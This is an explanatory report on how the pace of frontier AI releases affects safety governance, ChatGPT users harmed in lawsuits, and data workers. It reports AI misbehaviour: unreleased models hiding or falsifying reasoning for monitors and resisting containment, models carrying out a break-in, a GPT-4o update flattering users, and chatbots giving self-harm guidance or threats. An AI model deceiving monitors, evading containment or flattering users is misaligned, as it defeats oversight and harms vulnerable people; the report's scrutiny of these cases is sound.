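Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team is the clearest case of an executive linking a reorganisation to release speed. The team helped product staff turn the company's ethical principles into design decisions. It had about 30 people in 2020, about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and none after Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an October 2022 meeting in which John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Most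 of those who left the team that autumn moved to other parts of Microsoft. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its products.

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's reviews of privacy and social risks. Previously, a human reviewer had to approve a new feature before launch. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones. These reviews cover features of apps such as Instagram, not frontier models. For small changes, automated review could well be more consistent than a tired human reviewer. But the team that wants to launch the feature answers the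 questions, so a risk it hasn't noticed may never reach a reviewer.

xAI has hardly had a safety department to reorganise. In February 2026, after former employees complained to The Verge that the company neglected safety, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there and not the job of a separate department. Engineers should certainly care about the safety of what they build. But they also have deadlines, and if nobody's main job is to look for reasons to wait, fewer people will find them.

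Anthropic plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Amodei (2026) had explained why two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control them, and he promised to redouble the company's safety work.

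That is a big transfer compared with the March count. If Olson counted about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. Anthropic has grown since then, and may define safety work more broadly than Olson did. Moving engineers from improving models to making them safe helps the safety work and, unlike hiring, also slows the work of improving models. But the engineers will need time to learn safety work, and Anthropic could move them back.

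### Who can say no

Most safety staff can advise against a release, but very few people can stop one. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, an executive makes the final judgement, so a safety researcher who thinks a model isn't ready has to convince a manager, who has to convince that executive.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest formal check at either company below the full board. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it was supposed to review. Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became its chair. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's power to halt releases part of their agreements on OpenAI's restructuring, which makes it much harder for the company to abolish that power quietly. When the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had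 ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality, so outsiders don't know whether it has.

OpenAI's full board used an even greater power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with its members. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board lost three members who had focused on AGI safety, and Kokotajlo told Fortune that staff who worked mainly on AGI safety were becoming "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The episode would make any later board hesitate to overrule a popular chief executive, though it didn't directly test the directors' power over releases, because they weren't trying to stop a particular model.

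Employees could have similar influence at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's public mission, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the document Anthropic filed before selling shares. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not a safety body. Whether employees' influence helps or harms safety depends on what they want. Staff who own shares gain from a successful launch, but many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI.

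#### Objecting after the date is set

Anthropic's safety staff have been able to raise concerns directly with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In mid-February 2025, senior members of the safety team messaged him because they worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without the right safeguards, could help someone make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the release was only days away and that competitors were hurrying out their own models. Anthropic released the model on 24 February, after concluding that it did not yet need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

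Investigating a safety concern is much less disruptive early on. Suppose a tester wants an extra week to check a worrying result. Four weeks before launch, the check can run alongside other work without delaying the release. Two days before launch, it delays the release by nearly a week, which could cost the company millions of dollars. By then, the company may also have told customers the date, reserved computing capacity and briefed journalists. An executive will therefore probably want more evidence for the same concern than they would have wanted earlier.

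A fixed release date can also shift the burden of proof from the product team, which would otherwise have to show that the model is ready, to any tester who objects. Showing that a model isn't ready is especially hard when the problem is missing evidence, such as an experiment that nobody has had time to run.

Employees described this kind of pressure at OpenAI in May 2024. They told The Washington Post that the company planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and that it squeezed its tests for severe risks into about a week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners on safety.

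Late objections sometimes succeed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, and the company's head of safety systems publicly explained the decision. This suggests the safety staff had real influence, but it doesn't show who made the final decision or how much anyone argued about it.

#### Is competition the cause?

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School looks for a general pattern behind such cases. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has an ethical review process that has little effect on its decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical language mainly to look responsible. Suppression can happen without bad intent, when reviewers have too little time, no way to take a concern to someone powerful, or responsibilities so divided between departments that nobody can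 settle a dispute.

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft on their ethics structures, how much authority those structures had, the strength of competition, whether staff could escalate concerns, and the outcomes. He concluded that ethics teams at all four companies were visible to outsiders but usually only advisory, and that competition put them under more strain.

The description fits much of what happened at Microsoft and OpenAI, but the study is weak evidence that competition was the cause. Frimpong worked alone, using public documents and news reports without interviews or internal records, and he acknowledges these limits. He also chose companies that already had documented controversies or disputes over ethics. The comparison includes no companies that faced the same competition without such disputes, so it can't show how much difference competition makes.

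Timing also weakens the Google case, much of which concerns the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT set off the current race. Large companies may sideline awkward reviewers even when no rival is close. At Microsoft, Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict but still treated the company as an example of the risk. It is hard to see what evidence from a company in a competitive market would have counted against the theory.

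A better test would use companies' existing records of how often safety staff asked for a delay, how long before launch they asked, and how often they got it. If requests succeeded less often when a rival was about to release a model, that would be much stronger evidence. No major developer publishes these figures.

### Doubts about models still inside the company

By late 2026 some staff were objecting to more than individual launches. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning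 or written misleading versions of it for human monitors.

Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

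An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its delay in pretraining a recent model.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but they were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 1,000. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Named staff have said similar things, however. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. It is a good sign about Anthropic's tolerance of dissent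 that Hubinger could say this publicly while still employed there, but what he said about the problem itself is not reassuring.

Joe Benton (2026), who was about to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. He also thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to have avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

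An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so a veto over public releases wouldn't have prevented it. To prevent an incident like that, safety staff need a say in how the company trains a model, which systems the model can reach during tests, and when other employees can start using it.

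## What have hurried releases cost users?

Dozens of lawsuits blame ChatGPT for deaths, delusions and dangerous advice, and several allege that OpenAI released the model behind it too soon. Some of the harm is terrible, but haste caused it only if the developer skipped or cut short a test that would have found the fault. In other cases the company already knew about the risk, wanted the behaviour that caused the harm, or could have seen the problem only after people had used the product for months.

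### The week before GPT-4o

The lawsuits quote a Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, about the hurried week of severe-risk tests before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The article gives a more mixed picture than the lawsuits do. An unnamed representative of the team responsible for the tests acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week had been enough to complete them.

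The team had expected the problem, and in April it agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. Staff rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback plan was a sensible way to stop a fixed date from forcing the release of a dangerous model, but it protected users only if the hurried tests found the danger.

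The best-known lawsuit over GPT-4o comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. It also alleges that Sam Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The Post's article contains neither claim about Altman.

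The week of tests also had little to do with Adam's death. Outside red-teamers had worked on GPT-4o for about ten weeks in total, and the final week's tests checked for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Nobody has reported such a catastrophe from GPT-4o. A second week of the same tests would have revealed almost nothing about how the model responds to a lonely teenager.

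Testing GPT-4o with whole conversations before its release would have been more useful. The Raines' lawyers infer from results OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company had originally checked GPT-4o's handling of self-harm with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on single requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with whole conversations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the conversations may have been harder in other ways, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since its launch. But a model that responds safely at first and dangerously 20 messages later is a serious problem in a product built for long conversations.

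Haste might explain why OpenAI had no such test in May 2024. But if the lawyers' inference is right, it still had none when Adam died 11 months later. An extra month before the launch would have helped only if someone had thought to use it for such a test.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

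The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scored the model's responses with several reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like to hear that they are right, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. Combined with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily training can produce flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.75. If quality and approval count equally, the flattering answer wins by about 0.83 to 0.70.

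OpenAI's checks before the release gave these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a stronger account of the experts' doubts in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't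 explicitly flagged sycophancy. On either account, people responsible for catching such faults had noticed something wrong before the release.

OpenAI had an update with good scores and chose to release it despite what it called "subjective flags". The user trial had been especially persuasive. Four employees said people who got the update, HH, were more likely to come back every day, and by then the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery, so running it for another month would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

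A test for sycophancy could have caught the fault. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own. Delaying the release until that test was ready would probably have helped, though acting on the experts' objection would have been quicker.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update soon after users complained. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasts a few days can reach many people.

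The restored version, GG, was from late March. Altman had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. This decision may have mattered more than the release of HH, which was in use for a few days. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI chose it after the problem was widely known.

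OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even if the measurements looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, publish the known limitations of small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes address the actual failure because they give experts' judgement some weight when a user trial is favourable but the experts have concerns.

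GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the message said he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A developer can respond to a rival by changing how its model behaves as well as by releasing it sooner, and a longer evaluation period doesn't protect against such changes in behavior.

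### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the HH update, so the update played no part in his death. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late 2024, months before GG came out.

His parents' case relies heavily on his chat logs. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to draft a suicide note. They say that by March 2025 he was using it for nearly four hours a day.

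OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. It said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI also accused him of breaking its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

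Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. Over thousands of messages, a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give some very dangerous answers. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Nobody knows whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved better, and it may never be possible to tell from the chat logs.

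Longer testing might well have exposed the weakness in long conversations. But the Raines also object to rules that OpenAI wrote deliberately. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. Under new rules published five days before GPT-4o's launch, ChatGPT had to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but could not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations.

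The Raines argue that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI wanted to avoid flat refusals, which can leave a suicidal person with nowhere to turn. The revised rules still forbade encouraging or enabling self-harm. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended a firmer approach than the new rules, in which ChatGPT would immediately tell a suicidal user that it isn't human and can't give the support they need, then direct them to people who can. Whichever approach is best, OpenAI's was a policy choice that it could have reconsidered without more testing time.

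The Raines' last allegation is that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. The software also missed signs of risk, scoring the last photograph he sent at 0%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. If the software produced those flags at the time, OpenAI had much of the information it needed but lacked a procedure for acting on it, which longer testing before release would not have created.

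### Later lawsuits

Many more suits followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the people in five death claims: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three were adults, so age checks would not have protected them.

The suits allege different faults. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that GPT-4o validated whatever delusion a user presented. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, says the chatbot led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

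Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If that is right, part of the harm fell on someone who was not in the conversation.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from June, repeat the claim that OpenAI compressed months of testing into one week. Both quote the same anonymous employee from the Washington Post article, so they are not independent evidence for the claim. The lawsuits may still produce independent evidence, because plaintiffs can ask a court for internal documents and question staff under oath. In *An update on our mental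 health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

#### The states' suits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states' main claim is that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse the company of hurrying from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT gets adequate testing. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone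 can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards, in August 2026. Fortune points out that every incident in the suits may predate that version. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

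These suits provide less evidence about testing time than a reader might expect from how many there are. A state can show that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety without identifying a test that would have prevented a particular death. The allegations about hurried releases also rely on whistleblowers, some of whose complaints were already public.

### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on Hill and Valentino-DeVries's figure of about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time.

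| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that rare conditions are hard to count, because a detector that catches most real cases will also flag some healthy people. Suppose 0.1% of users were planning suicide, and the detector caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly half of them would not be planning suicide. It would also miss a fifth of those who were, along with anyone who never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

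Even a perfect count wouldn't show how ChatGPT affected these people, because many were ill or suicidal before they used it, and some turned to it for that reason. Any product with hundreds of millions of users would have many people in crisis among them.

In a September 2025 interview that the Raines quote, Altman made a similar estimate for deaths, suggesting that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. That is close to the number expected if ChatGPT had no effect. More than 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or about 14,000 a week, and roughly a tenth of the world's people were using ChatGPT. If its users were typical, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide each week.

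But a small increase in risk across so many people would still be a large harm. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, about 14 more people would die each week. Estimates like these can't distinguish that from a 1% decrease, which would mean about 14 fewer deaths each week.

### What studies have found

Case reports are the most vivid evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. These cases are strong reason to think something was wrong, especially since many are similar. But journalists find such cases by looking for them, so the count doesn't measure how common these crises are. It also doesn't establish how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

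In one of the larger studies, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and separately recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. The researchers had expected the humanlike voice mode to matter, but it made no difference. People who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used ChatGPT more.

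Ryan McBain and his colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, Fortune (2025) reported. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on slightly less direct high-risk questions. The researchers asked each question separately, so they could not detect safeguards that fail late in a conversation, the weakness that seems to have mattered most in Adam Raine's case.

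Safety tests should probably cover everyday and emotional conversations too. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbots, OpenAI's analysis found in September 2025 that 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT was unrelated to work. Maths and coding scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves in everyday and emotional conversations.

OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5 are the best evidence that more work before a release can help. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the version released on 15 August 2025 gave the desired kind of response 27% of the time. The improved version, which OpenAI described in late October, did so 92% of the time. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, so part of the gain may come from training the model towards OpenAI's definition of a good answer. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement,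 with 39% fewer undesired responses about mental health.

A couple of months of extra work could have given GPT-5's first users a noticeably safer chatbot. But if OpenAI had delayed GPT-5 to do that work, people would have spent those months using GPT-4o, which experts considered less safe.

#### A trial OpenAI could run

The missing evidence is an experiment that compares how different model versions affect users. OpenAI is unusually well placed to run one because it already gives different versions to different groups of users to see which they prefer. It could count signs of distress in the same trials.

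Suppose each version went to a million randomly chosen users. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 1,500 people in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week. If one version raised the rate by 10%, its group would have about 1,650. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 150, so a single week might be enough to detect the increase. However, the rate might also rise because a more sympathetic chatbot led people to reveal thoughts they already had. It would also be unethical to give a version to a million people while suspecting it would harm them. But OpenAI was already giving versions to users to see which one they came back to, and checking whether any users got worse would have made those trials safer.

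#### Harms that take months

Some harm takes longer to develop than a test with simulated conversations lasts. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died seven months later. A developer can simulate a long conversation in an afternoon, but that won't show how a real person's friendships change over half a year.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, roughly one every ten weeks. A month-long study of each would have taken nearly half the time until the next update, and a six-month study would have ended after the version it tested had been replaced. A company that changes its model this often can't learn about slow harms from pre-release testing alone. It has to monitor people already using the product, with their privacy protected, and be willing to withdraw a version that seems to be hurting them.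 In May 2026, OpenAI still described recognising risks that emerge only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

### Earlier warnings

People at OpenAI had worried about emotional dependence since at least 2020. Replika, an app that lets users create an AI friend, was then using the company's technology, and many of its users were falling in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other employees had argued that adults should be free to do as they liked.

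Microsoft provided a more public warning in February 2023, when it added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon capped conversations at five turns. A few more weeks of testing with long conversations could have caught the problem, and Microsoft had already had a chance to find it during its trial in India. The cap shows that a developer can fix such a fault quickly if it accepts a less engaging product. ChatGPT instead allowed long chats and remembered earlier ones.

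Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, attracted many teenagers. In December 2024 a Texas family sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his time online. The family claimed such responses were "inherent in the unreasonably dangerous design" of the product, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. If so, more testing would have confirmed the danger but not removed it. The company had to decide whether to offer minors a simulated friend at all, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

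xAI's chatbot, Grok, harmed people who had never used it. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X had Grok edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared almost undressed, and many of the pictures were visible to anyone on the site. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual images since the previous summer, so misuse of this kind was easy to predict. A tester could have found the fault with one photograph and one sentence, which makes a lack of testing time an unlikely explanation.

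## What does the pace cost the people who build and test the models?

Developers depend on far more people than they employ. Data workers label text and images, write sample answers and grade models' responses, usually for outsourcing companies hired by developers. Content moderators, who review social media posts, often work for the same companies under similar conditions. AI relies on millions of such workers, disproportionately in poorer countries, according to *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency, GIZ. When a developer hurries, these workers may get less time for each task, its engineers may work longer weeks, and its safety staff may have to decide whether to risk their jobs by objecting.

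### The people who labelled text for ChatGPT's filter

In November 2021, a year before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Nairobi. Many described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. Sama's staff labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material, and the filter later became part of ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) investigated the project for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, interviewing four of the roughly three dozen workers and reading hundreds of pages of internal documents.

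Perrigo reported that the workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama said this rate also covered its infrastructure, staff benefits and supervisors. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally.

The workers and Sama disagree about how fast the work was. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves about two to four minutes for each. Sama said the target was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and most people need at least four minutes just to read that much. The workers also said they rarely saw a counsellor because of pressure to be more productive, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

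A slower pace would have cost OpenAI very little. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, so paying for twice as much time on every passage would have added about another $200,000. The extra time wouldn't have changed the workers' hourly wage or what they had to read. Competition between chatbots can't explain the wage or the reading material either, because it had hardly begun in 2021.

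Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect images, some of them in illegal categories. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One said they had told managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

### Raters on a timer

In 2023, contractors who checked the answers of Google's Bard chatbot for as little as $14 an hour said conditions had become more frantic as companies competed. Popular Science reported this in *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which summarised interviews by Bloomberg.

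Two years later, about 1,400 people rated Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that pay started at $16 an hour, or at least $20 for "super raters", who usually had a master's or doctoral degree. Raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Content moderators at GlobalLogic had to be 97% accurate but couldn't ask each other too many questions.

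The most detailed American survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, which the union released on 30 September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. A few of the published percentages also contradict each other. The survey is good evidence that the problems workers reported exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

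Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those said that time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described being paid for five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. This is bad for the worker, and also for the model, because rushed ratings are less useful for training or testing it.

A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described a similar problem in red-teaming. Testers had two hours to make a model misbehave and were paid nothing if they failed. At a hypothetical rate of $20 an hour, a tester who succeeds in 60% of sessions would average $12 for each hour worked. If the developer makes the model safer and the success rate falls to 20%, that average drops to $4. A failed attack is useful evidence about a model, but testers on such a project risk going unpaid when they try something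 that might not work, so they have a good reason to repeat tricks they already know.

Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it always warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and pays at least the local minimum wage. It also said it offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The survey's respondents worked for many companies. Of these respondents, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a time limit on work with sensitive content.

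Raters also lose money when there is too little work. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them for time without tasks. If a worker earns the median wage of $15 an hour for the median 29 paid hours a week and waits another eight hours unpaid, their effective wage is about $11.80 an hour.

### Is speed or outsourcing to blame?

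Much of the harm to these workers comes from how companies employ them. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria use European data-protection law to request their files from Sama and Teleperformance, another outsourcing firm. Four of them got a contract or appointment letter. One contract lasted three months, and Sama renewed another worker's for one week. At both companies, up to 20% of monthly pay depended on targets that the contracts didn't specify. Teleperformance called one moderator a "customer service representative". Four cases are too few to represent an industry, and former moderators helped write the study, but the documents came from the companies themselves.

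Larger studies describe similar conditions. The 81 African workers who answered a questionnaire for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) were on short contracts and under psychological strain. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a 2025 survey by the labour-rights group Equidem, in which 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder. One worker could have reported several incidents, so fewer than 60 workers may have been harmed. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, based on 116 workers, blames intense targets along with informal employment and the power of the client companies.

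A developer with more time could relax the time limits and write clearer instructions. It would not necessarily pay better or offer longer contracts, and it might buy fewer hours of rating, which would hurt people who already wait for tasks. Direct employment could give workers sick pay, counselling and a secure contract without delaying a release. Workers would still see disturbing material in either case, because someone has to label what a filter should block, but a limit on daily exposure would reduce the harm.

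Speed and outsourcing also reinforce each other, because outsourcing companies have to compete for contracts. One worker on Google projects recalled a manager saying, before the outsourcing company had even won the project, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

### Suing a company that says it isn't the employer

Outsourcing makes it harder for workers to know whom to hold responsible. Google told The Nation that Hitachi employed GlobalLogic's raters and was responsible for their conditions. The US labour board ruled in January 2025 that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified that decision in April.

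Ricardo Levario, a GlobalLogic rater and union organiser, lost his job in February 2025 after raising pay issues. A labour board complaint, described in Fortune (2025), alleges that the company fired him for raising them. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation. According to AFP, almost 250 more of its workers lost their jobs that September, after several had complained about pay.

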